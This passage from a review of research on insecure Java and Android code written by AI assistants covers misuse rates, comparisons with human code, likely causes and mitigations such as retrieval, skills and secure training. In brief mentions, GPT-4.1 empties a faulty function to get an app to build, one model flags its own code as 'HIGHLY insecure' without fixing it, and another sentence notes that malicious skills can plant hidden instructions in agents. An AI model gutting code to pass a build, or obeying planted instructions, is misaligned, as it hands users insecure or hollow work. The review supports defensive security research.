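The table below gives the results from these and the earlier studies for each pattern. "None" means that none of them measured the pattern in Android code that an assistant wrote.

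| Pattern | Evidence from Android code | Closest other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust-all code | One example from a code-completion tool | Misuse rates for several models in ordinary Java |
| Weak encryption settings | One disputed example from the same tool | Misuse rates in ordinary Java |
| Hard-coded secrets | None | Misuse rates in ordinary Java, and cases in web applications |
| Fingerprint login without a key | All nine of the GPT-4 programs that could be scored | None |
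| Checking for a tampered app or device | None: 23 GPT-4 programs compiled, but none used the right interface | None |
| Components open to other apps | Counts of a missing setting in AppForge, but not of unsafe values | None |
| Implicit and pending intents | None | None |
| Loading code or resources from another app | One example from a code-completion tool | None |
| Unsafe WebView settings | None | Injection faults in web applications, which are only loosely related |
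| Unprotected storage | None | Badly protected tokens in web applications |
| Excess permissions | None | None |

Only the fingerprint result gives a misuse rate for Android code. The three code-completion examples come from Guardsquare and don't show how often an assistant suggests such code.

The Java results can partly fill the gap for encryption and, less reliably, for certificates. There are no comparable results for intents, exported components or permissions. No study described here has measured how often an assistant writes implicit pending intents or unprotected broadcast receivers, the two patterns behind most of the critical cases Gadient and colleagues found.

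## Telling copied mistakes from missing checks

GPT-4's insecure programs look much like the ones people write, perhaps because the model learned its mistakes from human code. It could also omit a check because the task doesn't mention it, because Java doesn't perform it by default, or because the model's training data predates current advice. The remedy depends on the cause. A clearer prompt may be enough if the task left out a requirement, but it may do less against an insecure pattern that training has made the model's most likely answer.

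The form of a mistake offers a clue to whether it was copied. An empty trust manager is extra code that switches off a working check, whereas a low-level socket without hostname verification lacks a few lines that a person or a model can leave out without ever having seen an insecure example.

### Copied snippets and shared templates

Insecure Android code spread widely before coding assistants existed, partly through Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site where programmers post code for others to use. *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues, 2017) measured how much of that code reached Google Play.

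They collected the site's Android posts and kept the snippets that called a security interface. Reviewers labelled 1,360 of these as secure or insecure, and the team trained a classifier on the labels to judge the whole collection. The classifier rated 1,161 of 3,834 distinct snippets (30%) as insecure. The team then searched 1,305,820 free apps for code with the same structure.

About 15.4% of the apps contained a security-related snippet from the site, and 97.9% of those contained an insecure one. One snippet, an insecure trust manager, accounted for most of these cases. It appeared in 180,388 apps, while all the other insecure snippets together appeared in 43,941. Among the snippets for secure connections, insecure ones appeared in 183,268 apps and secure ones in only 441. This imbalance is partly expected, because an app that keeps Android's default checks doesn't need a snippet.

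Warnings on the site didn't stop the spread. Readers had commented that the trust manager was unsafe, but snippets with such comments appeared in more apps than snippets without them, perhaps because popular snippets attract more copying and more comments.

A match between an app's code and a Stack Overflow snippet doesn't prove that the code came from Stack Overflow. The app's developer and the person who posted the snippet could both have copied it from a third site. Most of the matches for insecure connections were to code posted in questions, so some developers may have posted code that was already in their apps. Fischer and colleagues still consider Stack Overflow the likely source, partly because snippets with more views appeared in more apps.

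Online app generators were another route. These websites let people without programming skills assemble an app from ready-made parts. In *The Rise of the Citizen Developer* (2018), Oltrogge, Derr and colleagues searched 2,291,898 free Google Play apps for traces of generators, such as shared signing keys and file names. They attributed 255,216 apps (11.1%) to 28 generators. The true number is probably higher, because they could only count apps from generators they recognized.

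The researchers signed up with the 13 most popular generators and built simple test apps with each. For each generator, they compared the test apps' compiled code with that of ten randomly chosen Google Play apps made with it. Eleven of the 13 put the same code into every app and changed only a configuration file, so a flaw in that code reached every customer.

- Six generators produced apps that accepted any self-signed certificate.
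- Seven misused cryptography. Five of them relied on predictable random numbers, and three used ECB mode.
- All 60,314 apps from the generator Seattle Cloud contained the same unprotected content provider, through which another app could read the account names and passwords stored in the app.
- Among the generators that put the same code into every app, even a "Hello World" app requested between 7 and 21 permissions, including access to the camera and contacts.

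The cause is much clearer here than in the Stack Overflow study, because the researchers could match the compiled code to the service that produced it. Outsiders can't trace GPT-4's mistakes in the same way, because a language model usually writes a different program each time and OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's training data.

### GPT-4 and the code on GitHub

Mousavi and colleagues noticed several similarities between GPT-4's programs and human code. GPT-4's misuse rate for cryptography was 62%, close to the 64% for Java projects on GitHub. All 20 types of misuse in its programs are common in real software. GPT-4 also kept choosing interfaces that Google had replaced.

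The two rates count different things, so the match between them is weak evidence of copying. Mousavi and colleagues call it only a "potential correlation". If GPT-4 repeated mistakes about as often as people make them, its rate for each job should be close to the human rate for that job. The Stack Overflow answers that Fischer's reviewers labelled allow a rough check of this.

| Job | Insecure snippets in Stack Overflow answers | GPT-4 programs with a misuse |
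|---|---|---|
| Symmetric encryption | 159 of 189 (84%) | 89 of 89 (100%) |
| Public-key encryption | 13 of 59 (22%) | 20 of 85 (24%) |
| Hashing | 14 of 392 (4%) | 16 of 86 (19%) |
| Random numbers | 29 of 30 (97%) | 3 of 87 (3%) |

Small differences mean little, because the two teams used different rules and Stack Overflow can be only a small part of what GPT-4 learned from. But the difference for random numbers is too large to dismiss. Nearly all the snippets gave the random-number generator a fixed starting value, a mistake GPT-4 seldom made.

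The finding about the 20 types depends partly on the method. The researchers looked for misuse with a tool and a list, both based on mistakes people are known to make, so they could have missed mistakes that only language models make. With Google sign-in, for example, they checked for seven known types and found six.

The outdated interfaces are more informative. GPT-4's training data ran to September 2021, about three years after Google deprecated the fingerprint interface that most of its programs still used. Nine programs used the replacement, Biometrics, so GPT-4 had some knowledge of it. A likelier reason for the use of the older interface is that the training data contained more examples of it.

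Most of the programs that compiled used SafetyNet Attestation to check whether someone had tampered with an app. Google deprecated that interface in 2023, after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model could not have learned that it was out of date.

GPT-4 may also have made some of its good choices because they were common in its training data. For example, the safe flow it chose for signing in with Google is one of the most common in real software.

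### Other ways to reach the same mistake

Each possible cause predicts mistakes in different places, and each has results that it explains badly.

| Possible cause | Where mistakes should appear | A result that fits | A result that doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code is common in the training data | Where people often make the mistake, even if the model can describe the safe method | GPT-4 used MD5 while recommending SHA-256 | GPT-4 rarely used a fixed starting value for random numbers |
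| The task doesn't state the requirement | Where the task leaves a security decision open | None of GPT-4's socket programs verified the hostname | About half of GPT-4's programs got hostname verification wrong when asked for it |
| The interface has an unsafe default | Where the code leaves an option unset | Java uses ECB when a program asks only for "AES" | Trust-all code replaces a safe default |
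| The model's knowledge is out of date | In methods that were once acceptable | GPT-4 used SafetyNet | GPT-5.5 still hard-coded passwords, which was never good practice |

Lu and colleagues think unstated requirements are the likelier explanation for the misuse in their Java tests. The tasks with the highest rates of misuse require several decisions that the task description doesn't mention. Deriving a key from a password, for instance, requires a random salt, enough rounds and a safe way to obtain the password. Lu and colleagues call this a problem of "constraint completion", in which the model writes a plausible program but doesn't meet all the unstated requirements.

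GPT-5.5's hashing results support this, because the model chose broken functions only when the task didn't mention checking whether data had changed. But they don't rule out learned patterns. That task used the phrase "message digest", which may be more common in old tutorials and so steer the model towards old code.

Asking for security in general terms has had mixed results. When Lu and colleagues told the models to write secure, modern code, GPT-5.5's misuse rate fell from 36.6% to 17.7%, but Llama 3.3's fell by only about five percentage points. GPT-5.5 could evidently avoid many of its mistakes when asked for secure code. For Llama, either the instruction was too vague or the lack of security requirements in the prompt was not the main cause of its mistakes.

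Java's default encryption mode shows how people and models could make the same mistake independently:

```java
Cipher cipher = Cipher.getInstance("AES");
```

This line doesn't specify a mode, so Java uses ECB. Fischer's reviewers found the same fault in Stack Overflow answers of fewer than five lines. Anyone who writes the shortest working version will get ECB, whether or not they have seen someone else do it.

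The default can't be the whole explanation, because some of GPT-4's programs named ECB explicitly. Mousavi and colleagues don't report how many of the 86 programs with this fault did so. They also point out that when an interface is hard to use safely, people write insecure code with it, and some of that code ends up in training data. A bad default could therefore cause mistakes through the examples a model learns from, as well as directly.

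Trust-all code is the hardest mistake to explain unless the model learned the pattern, because disabling the default checks takes extra code. But the Java tests required a trust manager, and a model might produce an empty method as an unfinished stub, since that is the shortest one that compiles. In the AppForge tests, GPT-4.1 similarly emptied a faulty function to get an app to build.

Old knowledge probably explains some of the mistakes that disappeared between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5, such as short RSA keys and outdated authentication codes. MD5 is a less convincing example because GPT-4 sometimes gave the newer advice but didn't apply it. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) cites work by Kharma and colleagues in which models often used outdated practices, though the extent varied by language and library.

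### When people and models get the same task

*Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* (Asare, Nagappan and Asokan, 2022) directly compares people and a model on the same job, using real vulnerabilities from C and C++ projects. The tested version of Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, mainly completed code.

The researchers took 153 files in which a developer had introduced a vulnerability and later fixed it. They deleted the vulnerable lines and everything after them from each file, then let Copilot continue. They compared its top suggestion with both the original mistake and the fix. When the suggestion didn't exactly match either one, three programmers judged whether it was close enough to count, without knowing which version was vulnerable.

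| Copilot's suggestion | Exact match | After review by programmers |
|---|---|---|
| The original vulnerability | 35 | 51 (33.3%) |
| The developer's fix | 31 | 39 (25.5%) |
| Neither | 87 | 63 (41.2%) |

Asare and colleagues concluded that Copilot was not as bad as human developers. But the design favours Copilot, because the human had written vulnerable code in every case. Copilot might have done worse than the human in cases where the human wrote safe code. The researchers also didn't check the 63 remaining suggestions for other vulnerabilities, so some of those may have been unsafe.

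The results varied with the type of flaw, and Copilot left out some kinds of checks more often than others. When the human mistake was a failure to check input, Copilot never produced the fix. Its code either repeated the mistake or matched neither the mistake nor the fix. It was more likely to produce the fix for integer overflows and missing null-pointer checks.

Some of the suggestions may have been copied from Copilot's training data, since the projects were public. GitHub reported that Copilot copied passages of more than 150 characters only about 1% of the time. Most suggestions in the experiment were longer than that, and 66 of the 153 matched the developers' code exactly, far more than you'd expect from GitHub's figure. But the fixes were public too, and Copilot reproduced almost as many fixes exactly as vulnerabilities, so if it was copying, it wasn't copying only mistakes.

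Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams (2024), in *Just another copy and paste?*, gave ChatGPT the text of Java security questions from Stack Overflow and compared its code with the code in people's answers. They used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and included only code that compiled, which left 108 pairs of snippets. The static analyser CodeQL reported 248 vulnerabilities in ChatGPT's code and 302 in the human code.

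ChatGPT's code and the human code were mostly vulnerable on the same questions. CodeQL found vulnerabilities in ChatGPT's code for 77 of the 87 questions and in the human code for 75, with an overlap of 81%. The most common types of vulnerability also ranked in the same order, with weak cryptographic algorithms first. ChatGPT's code had 17 certificate and hostname flaws, and the human code had 16.

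Yet only a quarter of the distinct vulnerabilities appeared in both answers in a pair. ChatGPT hard-coded credentials in 36 places, compared with 20 in the human code, while people mishandled the random-number seed 16 times and ChatGPT never did. If the model had been copying those particular answers, far more of the flaws should have matched. The results fit better with people and ChatGPT using the same common patterns, or with the questions being hard for anyone to answer securely. However, ChatGPT received the whole question, so it could also have taken mistakes from any insecure code in the prompt.

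### Models that do worse than the human code

The largest comparison so far suggests that the problem in Java may go beyond reproducing insecure code. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) collected 787,562 Python, Java and C functions from public projects. They gave three families of models each function's opening line and the comment describing its purpose, and asked the models to write the rest. They then ran the static analyser Semgrep on the original functions and the models' versions.

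These are the results for the 221,795 Java functions. The last three columns count individual findings.

| Author | Functions with a security finding | Sensitive data in logs | Hard-coded credentials | Unsafe file paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.0% | 3,736 | 784 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 6.1% | 9,271 | 901 | 4 |
| ChatGPT | 8.2% | 6,915 | about 1,700 | 2,886 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 19.6% | 30,031 | 5,199 | 3,738 |

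All three models produced more insecure functions than people did, even though their functions were about half as long on average. Qwen's code had 1.6 times as many serious findings as the human code, ChatGPT's had 7.3 times as many, and DeepSeek's had 10.9 times as many. These findings are alerts from a tool, and the published analysis doesn't establish how many an attacker could exploit.

A model that copied mistakes from this kind of project at the usual human rate would not produce hundreds of times as many unsafe file paths. The model could still have learned the insecure code from people, because training data also includes tutorials and short examples, which often print private values or include a password in the code for convenience. Another plausible cause is that the model was given only a description of one function, while the human author could see where the project kept its credentials.

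Improta and colleagues think the models' functions are short partly because they leave out error handling and input checks. That would support the idea of missing checks, but they inferred it from the functions' size and structure rather than from a count of omitted checks.

The pattern changed in C, where people's functions had 29,164 findings for classic buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, while the models' had between 14,231 and 22,454. Human C functions were more than twice as long, which left more room for overflows. OpenAI's model and DeepSeek did worse than people on race conditions, in which another process can change a file after the program checks it but before the program uses it. An earlier version of the study, *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), covered only Python and Java and found the models' code less secure in both.

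Chong and colleagues, whose work Livshits summarizes, reached a different result for C code when they compared GPT-4o with people on small programming problems. GPT-4o's code had 11.2% more security issues on one set of tasks and 7.1% more on another, often because it lacked checks on buffer size. Those tasks are very different from functions taken from large projects, so the choice of task may explain much of the disagreement.

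Most of the models in these comparisons are old. Improta and colleagues tested a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks and found security problems in about a third of its answers. They chose those tasks because earlier code for them contained many faults, so that figure is not a normal failure rate. None of the comparisons included the flagship models of late 2026 or focused specifically on Android code written by an assistant.

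### Experiments that could separate the causes

The most revealing test for trust-all code would be an ordinary Android request, such as asking an assistant to fetch a customer's balance over HTTPS without mentioning certificates. The shortest correct program keeps the default certificate checks. If the assistant added an empty trust manager, which disables them, neither an unsafe default nor a missing requirement would explain it. The best remaining explanation would be a learned pattern. In the closest published result, GPT-5.5 added a few faulty certificate checks to its key-storage programs without being asked, but that task was not an ordinary request.

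Researchers could test for missing requirements by running the same task twice and adding one sentence the second time, such as an instruction to verify the server's hostname. A general request for secure code is less useful because it doesn't show which requirement the model had missed. If the model still omits the check after a specific instruction, the original prompt's wording wasn't the only problem.

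Researchers could measure the effect of defaults by comparing two interfaces for the same job, one safe by default and one not. Java already has such a pair for hostname verification, which `HttpsURLConnection` does by default and `SSLSocket` does not. The researchers would have to accept programs that use either interface and record whether each program named an insecure option or left the option unset. That record would show how much of GPT-4's ECB problem came from Java's default.

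Outdated knowledge is easy to confuse with a tendency to reproduce common code. To tell them apart, researchers could first ask the model which fingerprint interface Android currently recommends, then give it a programming task. If the model names Biometrics but writes code with the old interface, outdated knowledge isn't the cause. If it names the old interface, adding current documentation to the prompt should change its answer.

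Showing that a model inherited a particular mistake requires access to its training data. Researchers could count how often each insecure pattern appears there and check whether the model's mistakes follow those counts across tasks. A better test would be to train two copies of a small model on the same data, except with trust-all code removed for one copy, and give both the same tasks. If only the copy that had seen trust-all code wrote it, that would be direct evidence that the model learned the mistake from its examples.

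## Reducing insecure code while it is being written

GPT-5.5 wrote far fewer insecure Java programs when Lu and colleagues put relevant security material in its prompt. Its misuse rate fell from 37% to between 6% and 14%, depending on how they searched for the material. Llama 3.3 also did much better with well-chosen material. A general instruction to write secure code helped both models less.

Any developer can add text to a prompt. Other measures retrain the model or change how it selects each token (a word or part of a word), and they usually require more access than a commercial assistant gives its customers.

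| Measure | What it changes | Who can use it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security instruction | The prompt | Anyone | A few extra lines of text |
| Retrieval | The prompt | Anyone with a collection of documents and a search tool | Maintaining the collection, and longer prompts |
| Skill | What an agent reads for certain tasks | Anyone who uses an agent | Longer prompts, and having to trust the skill's author |
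| Security training | The model itself | Anyone who has the model's weights | Labelled examples and a training run |
| Co-decoding | The choice of each token | Anyone who can read the model's token probabilities | A second model that runs alongside the first |

None of the studies below reports how much a measure improved Android code.

### Asking for secure code

Lu's instruction told the models to act as a senior software engineer and avoid insecure or outdated algorithms, without naming any particular mistake. It cut GPT-5.5's misuse rate by 18.9 percentage points and Llama's by 5.2. When the researchers resampled their tasks, the reduction held for GPT-5.5 but was less stable for Llama.

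Security instructions in the prompt also had little effect on earlier models. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) found that they made no significant difference. Morkonda and colleagues found that asking for secure code helped only sometimes. They also describe a model that wrote unsafe code and, instead of fixing it, added a comment calling it "HIGHLY insecure".

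More detailed instructions don't always work better. *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026), written for the consultancy IOActive, compares six levels of security prompting. Its benchmark has 730 coding requests, and automated detectors give each answer two points if it is secure, one if it is partly protected and none if it is vulnerable. The table shows the percentage of available points that six of the nine models earned.

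| Model | No mention of security | "Write secure code" | Threat named | Principles | Secure and insecure examples | Model reviews its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.9 | 61.7 | 59.9 | 60.5 | 61.8 | 61.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.3 | 59.1 | 58.2 | 60.7 | 59.8 | 61.9 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 54.1 | 51.1 | 54.2 | 54.5 | 59.0 | 54.2 |
| Qwen 3 Coder (30B) | 55.6 | 54.6 | 55.6 | 56.8 | 58.6 | 56.4 |
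| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 56.3 | 51.0 | 53.3 | 53.9 | 56.8 | 53.5 |
| CodeLlama (34B) | 60.3 | 53.9 | 54.5 | 55.2 | 56.0 | 53.6 |

Simply asking for secure code lowered the scores of seven of the nine models, though it accounted for nearly all of Claude Opus's improvement. Five models did best when the prompt contained examples of secure and insecure code. Flood's figures for Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 Coder don't support his advice to leave security out of prompts for models that developers run on their own machines.

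Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. In a separate test, using the setting that makes answers most varied, a model's best and worst scores across five runs differed by 6.65 points on average. The score also doesn't measure whether the code works, which may help explain why StarCoder2, a small and fairly old open model, ranked above GPT-5.4 in the main test.

Unlike Lu's tests, IOActive's include some mobile code. Thirteen of the requests were for Kotlin, and in the main test the detectors flagged 119 of the 351 Kotlin answers (33.9%) across all systems. All 27 answers to one request counted as vulnerable because they lacked certificate pinning, even though Google advises Android developers against pinning. Flood doesn't break down the prompting results by language, so we can't tell whether any instruction made the Kotlin code safer.

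Insecure code already in a project can also make an agent's new code less secure, even when the agent is reminded about security. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) gave agents the same tasks with secure or insecure code around them. Their code was less secure in the insecure projects, with an average gap of 7.8% for web back ends and 35.4% for C and C++ repositories. A general security reminder raised the share of secure answers but didn't remove the effect of the insecure code. An instruction to follow the existing style widened the gap.

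Warning the agents to be careful about existing code narrowed the gap, but partly because they also learned less from secure code. The agents could identify the flaw in at least 64.2% of cases and still reproduced it, so ignorance was not the main problem. When the researchers asked why they had reproduced it, the agents often cited the style of the existing code. An Android project with an old trust-all class might well have the same effect on an agent, though the study didn't test one.

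### Finding the right material for each task

Retrieval gives the model a few relevant passages in place of a general request. Lu and colleagues set it up in four steps.

1. They divided documents into passages of about 500 words, but kept each code example whole.
2. An embedding model converted every passage into a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. The same model converted the task description, and the search picked the five passages whose numbers were closest to it.
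4. The researchers inserted those passages into the prompt after the task, and GPT-5.5 or Llama wrote the program.

They tried three embedding models, from Jina AI, Alibaba (Qwen) and OpenAI, and compared them with an ordinary keyword search, which ranks passages by the words they share with the task. A keyword search can miss a passage on hostname verification if the request is to "check the server's name", because the two have few words in common. An embedding search, which matches by meaning, would find it.

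The collection held 2,954 items, nearly all of them official Java documentation. The last column shows what the Jina search chose from it.

| Material | Items | Share of Jina's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Reference pages for Java's security interfaces | 1,269 | 25.6% |
| Official developer guides | 1,645 | 28.3% |
| OWASP guidance | 7 | 3.3% |
| Secure code examples | 20 | 28.9% |
| Descriptions of known misuses | 13 | 13.9% |

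The researchers took the code examples from official samples and tutorials, then checked them with CryptoGuard and by hand so that the models wouldn't copy a known misuse. Each misuse description explains a mistake, its consequence and how to avoid it.

These are the resulting misuse rates. In the last row, Lu's first author chose the passages for each job by hand.

| Added to the task | Llama 3.3 | GPT-5.5 |
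|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.5% | 36.6% |
| General security instruction | 53.3% | 17.7% |
| Passages from keyword search | 50.6% | 13.2% |
| Passages from search by meaning (Jina) | 25.8% | 5.6% |
| Passages from search by meaning (Qwen) | 27.8% | 14.2% |
| Passages from search by meaning (OpenAI) | 29.5% | 7.4% |
| Passages chosen by hand | 21.5% | 9.1% |

Searching by meaning cut the misuse rate by 29.0 to 32.7 percentage points for Llama and by 22.4 to 31.0 for GPT-5.5. The retrieved passages didn't generally stop the models from producing valid programs. With the OpenAI search, 91.4% of GPT-5.5's attempts were valid programs with no misuse found, up from 59.8% without help.

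The quality of the search mattered a great deal for Llama. The keyword search found at least one of the hand-picked passages for only half of the 36 tasks, compared with 86% to 92% for the searches by meaning. GPT-5.5 improved about as much with the keyword search as with the Qwen search. Perhaps even loosely related security text was enough to make it write safer code, as the general instruction had been.

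The main ongoing drawback is longer requests, since five passages of 500 words add about 2,500 words to each one. Someone also has to keep the collection up to date. An Android team would need different documents, because Java's guides explain how to write certificate checks that Android apps seldom need.

### Documentation, examples or a list of mistakes

Lu and colleagues compared the kinds of material by restricting the Qwen search to one kind at a time. The table shows the share of valid programs, the misuse rate and the joint yield, which is the share of all attempts that produced a valid program with no misuse found.

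| Material supplied | Llama: valid | Llama: misuse | Llama: joint yield | GPT-5.5: valid | GPT-5.5: misuse | GPT-5.5: joint yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1% | 58.5% | 37.4% | 94.4% | 36.6% | 59.8% |
| Whole collection | 97.3% | 27.8% | 70.3% | 100.0% | 14.2% | 85.8% |
| Reference pages | 85.3% | 45.7% | 46.3% | 98.2% | 23.1% | 75.6% |
| Developer guides | 79.9% | 39.4% | 48.4% | 99.5% | 14.0% | 85.6% |
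| Code examples | 97.5% | 21.4% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 10.5% | 89.5% |
| Known misuses | 85.1% | 29.5% | 60.0% | 94.1% | 0.0% | 94.1% |

Reference pages helped least, probably because they describe what each option does but not which one to choose. Both models did better with the 20 code examples than with the whole collection. An example shows every step of a working, secure program, including steps the task doesn't mention. Llama produced fewer valid programs with the guides or reference pages than with no help, so adding documentation can make a weaker model's code worse.

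These rankings are uncertain. When the researchers resampled their tasks, only the list of known misuses clearly differed from the whole collection, and only for GPT-5.5.

With that list, GPT-5.5 wrote 1,016 valid programs, and the researchers found no misuse in any of them. Its validity rate was 94.1%, down from 100% with the whole collection but almost the same as with no help. The joint yield was the highest in the study.

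The zero is weak evidence about faults outside the list. Lu and colleagues score programs for 13 types of misuse, and the 13 descriptions come from the same earlier study as those types, so GPT-5.5 was in effect given the scoring criteria before it wrote the code. A program could avoid all 13 and still log a password or have some other flaw that the researchers didn't score. The Jina search has the same problem to a lesser degree, since about one in seven of its passages came from the list.

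But many mistakes in real apps are already known, so a short list of them could still be useful. The required `main` function also didn't force GPT-5.5 to hard-code passwords, because with the list it wrote programs for the same tasks in the same format and hard-coded none.

### Skills for coding agents

A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference documents, that an agent loads when a task requires it. *How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection* (2026) cites tests in which skills improved agents' work by amounts that varied with the task. It also cites research showing that a malicious skill can give an agent hidden instructions.

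IOActive tested one security skill for writing code. OpenAI's Codex app, running GPT-5.4, scored 78.7% on the 730 requests without the skill and 83.8% with it. Vulnerable answers fell from 125 to 90. IOActive reports only one score for each set-up, so chance may account for some of the gain.

Running the models in a coding app made a bigger difference than adding the skill. GPT-5.4 scored 59.5% when IOActive sent it the same requests directly, and 19 points higher in the Codex app without the skill. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 7.5 points from running in Claude Code. The tests don't show which part of each app caused the improvement.

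In April 2026, Google released its first official skills for Android, along with a command-line tool and the Android Knowledge Base, which lets agents search Google's current documentation. Fernando and de la Canal (2026), in *Android CLI and skills*, report that agents setting up projects with the tool used over 70% fewer tokens and finished three times as fast. They don't report any effect on security.

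Android Developers now lists 36 skills. Two are mainly about security. One covers intents and components, and the other audits an app's permissions. None of the 36 is about certificate checks or encryption.

The intent skill covers the patterns behind most of the critical cases that Gadient and colleagues found in human-written apps. Android Developers' *Android intent and component security best practices* tells agents to keep components closed to other apps unless they need to be open, to protect custom broadcast receivers, and to make pending intents unchangeable by default:

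```kotlin
val open = Intent(context, ReminderActivity::class.java)
val pending = PendingIntent.getActivity(
    context, 0, open, PendingIntent.FLAG_IMMUTABLE
)
```

The first line names the screen that should open, and the flag stops another app from altering the intent. If an app needs a changeable pending intent, the skill requires that intent to name its target.

One of the skill's examples, a function for validating an incoming intent, checks only that the intent contains a field called `VALID_PAYLOAD_MARKER`, which any sender could add. The function is presumably a placeholder, but an agent that copied it would write what looks like a security check but provides no protection. Lu's results suggest that examples strongly influence what a model writes, so a model could repeat a mistake in one.

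The skill excludes network security, and the published error rates are for certificates and encryption, not intents. The published guidance therefore barely covers the errors that have been measured.

Alcérreca (2026) explains in *Inside Android Skills* that Google tests each of its skills on tasks that an agent should complete with the skill and fail without it. An automated system builds the result, and a language model checks it against a list of requirements. Google may well have evidence that the intent skill works, but it has published no results for that skill.

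Alcérreca also says that Google normally writes a skill only if the best models fail without one, even with access to the documentation. The lack of a certificate skill could mean that those models already handle certificates well, or that Google hasn't tested them on this task.

Each skill adds 100 to 200 tokens to every task, even when the agent doesn't use it, and often thousands once it loads. Android Developers' *Overview of Android skills* recommends keeping a skill's main instructions to between 2,500 and 5,000 tokens. Alcérreca considers basic skills a waste with the best models but useful with small ones and for work on old code, where models tend to imitate the outdated patterns already there.

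A team can also write its own guidance in an instruction file such as `AGENTS.md`, which many tools read at the start of a session and follow throughout (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026, *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*). Alcérreca suggests using this file to tell the agent to consult Android's documentation. This seems worthwhile because official guides reduced misuse for both models in Lu's results, but nobody has published a test of this approach on Android security.

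### Training a model on secure and insecure pairs

Researchers have also tried to make models produce secure code without developers having to ask for it. An early method, prefix tuning, leaves the model unchanged but adds a small trained component that steers its output. According to Livshits, it raised the share of CodeGen-2.7B's programs that were secure from 59% to 92%, but could also make the code less likely to work.

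SafeCoder, which He and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes the model's weights. It trains on pairs of programs that do the same job and differ only in security, such as these two lines of Python:

```python
key = RSA.generate(bits=2048)   # secure
key = RSA.generate(bits=1024)   # insecure
```

Only the key length matters here, so SafeCoder ignores the tokens that the two versions share. It adjusts the model to reduce two quantities, called losses:

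> secure loss = −Σ mₜ log P(tokenₜ)
>
> insecure loss = −Σ mₜ log(1 − P(tokenₜ))

P is the probability the model assigns to a token given everything before it. The mask m is 1 where the two programs differ and 0 elsewhere. Reducing the first loss makes "2048" more likely, and reducing the second makes "1024" less likely.

To find such pairs, the team searched GitHub for changes whose descriptions suggested a security fix, then used CodeQL to confirm that each change had fixed something. They mixed the pairs with 5 to 12 times as many ordinary training examples so that the model wouldn't lose its other abilities. Across 60 test scenarios, models trained this way wrote secure code about 90% of the time, compared with about 60% without this training. Their scores on general programming and knowledge tests hardly changed.

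Those results come from separate tests of security and ability. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (2024) criticized this practice and introduced CodeGuard+, a benchmark that scores both together.

Later work has mostly looked for better training material or a better training signal. *ProSec* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2025) used invented coding scenarios designed to provoke insecure answers. The scenarios produced 25 times as much vulnerable code as ordinary training tasks, and the resulting models were 25.2% to 35.4% more secure than those from earlier work. *DeepGuard* (2026) draws on several of the model's internal layers, whereas most methods use only the last. It improved results on types of vulnerability left out of its training, which is the kind of evidence that Lu's misuse list lacks. However, *DeepGuard* was tested mainly on single functions in Python, C and C++.

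In reinforcement learning, the model writes a program, receives a score, and becomes more likely to write programs that score well, so it doesn't need a correct answer to copy. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) runs each Python program's tests and deducts points for faults that a static analyser finds. It gives partial credit because models seldom pass every test at first and would learn very little from an all-or-nothing score.

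A model trained this way can learn to avoid only the weaknesses the analyser recognizes. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) tries to address this limit by training a second model to judge the code. This second model analyses what the code does, lists the weaknesses it might have, and examines each one before classifying the code as vulnerable or not. That could cover more kinds of weakness, but the code-writing model is also trained on any errors in these classifications.

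*SecureVibe* (2026) applies security training to whole coding agents. To decide what to teach, the researchers compared the work of GPT-5.6 Sol with that of Qwen 3.5 35B, a less secure agent. GPT-5.6 Sol more often identified a relevant risk in advance, wrote a protection against it and tested the protection. These steps were also more common in its secure solutions than in its insecure ones. This correlation doesn't prove that making an agent plan for security would make its code safer.

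### Steering the choice of each token

CoSec (2024) leaves the main model unchanged and runs a small model trained on secure code alongside it. *CoGATE* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes how its successor, CoSec+, chooses each token. The small model proposes a token, and the system divides the main model's probability for that token by the small model's. If the result is above a threshold, normally 0.3, the system accepts the proposal. Otherwise, the main model chooses the token.

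Oddly, this rule gives the small security model more influence when it is unsure, which is likely to happen with code unlike its training examples. Suppose the main model gives the proposed token a probability of 10%. If the security model gives it 50%, the ratio is 0.2 and the system rejects the token. If the security model gives it only 20%, the ratio is 0.5 and the system accepts it.

CoGATE ignores the small model when that model's confidence is too low. On a benchmark with types of weakness that were not in CoGATE's training, StarCoder-7B with CoGATE produced a working and secure program within ten attempts for 35.2% of tasks, 2.4 percentage points more than with CoSec+.

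Running a second model also slows down the first. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) lists this as a drawback of CoSec and compares CoSec with model editing, which changes the main model directly. For a team that uses a commercial assistant, the larger obstacle is access to the model. CoGATE needs the main model's probabilities for every token, and DeepGuard needs its internal layers, which closed models don't expose. An Android team could use these methods with an open model on its own machines but would need secure and insecure Kotlin examples to train on.

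Livshits argues that steering of this kind only makes insecure code less likely, and that guarantees require hard rules about what a model may write. Some rules are easy to apply as the code appears, such as a ban on `AES/ECB`. A rule requiring a hostname check is harder to apply, because the model might still add the check at any point before the program is finished. Livshits therefore favours diffusion models, which draft the whole program at once. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) keeps the usual kind of model and runs an analyser after each completed line, deleting flagged code so that the model can try again.

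## Checking generated code before release

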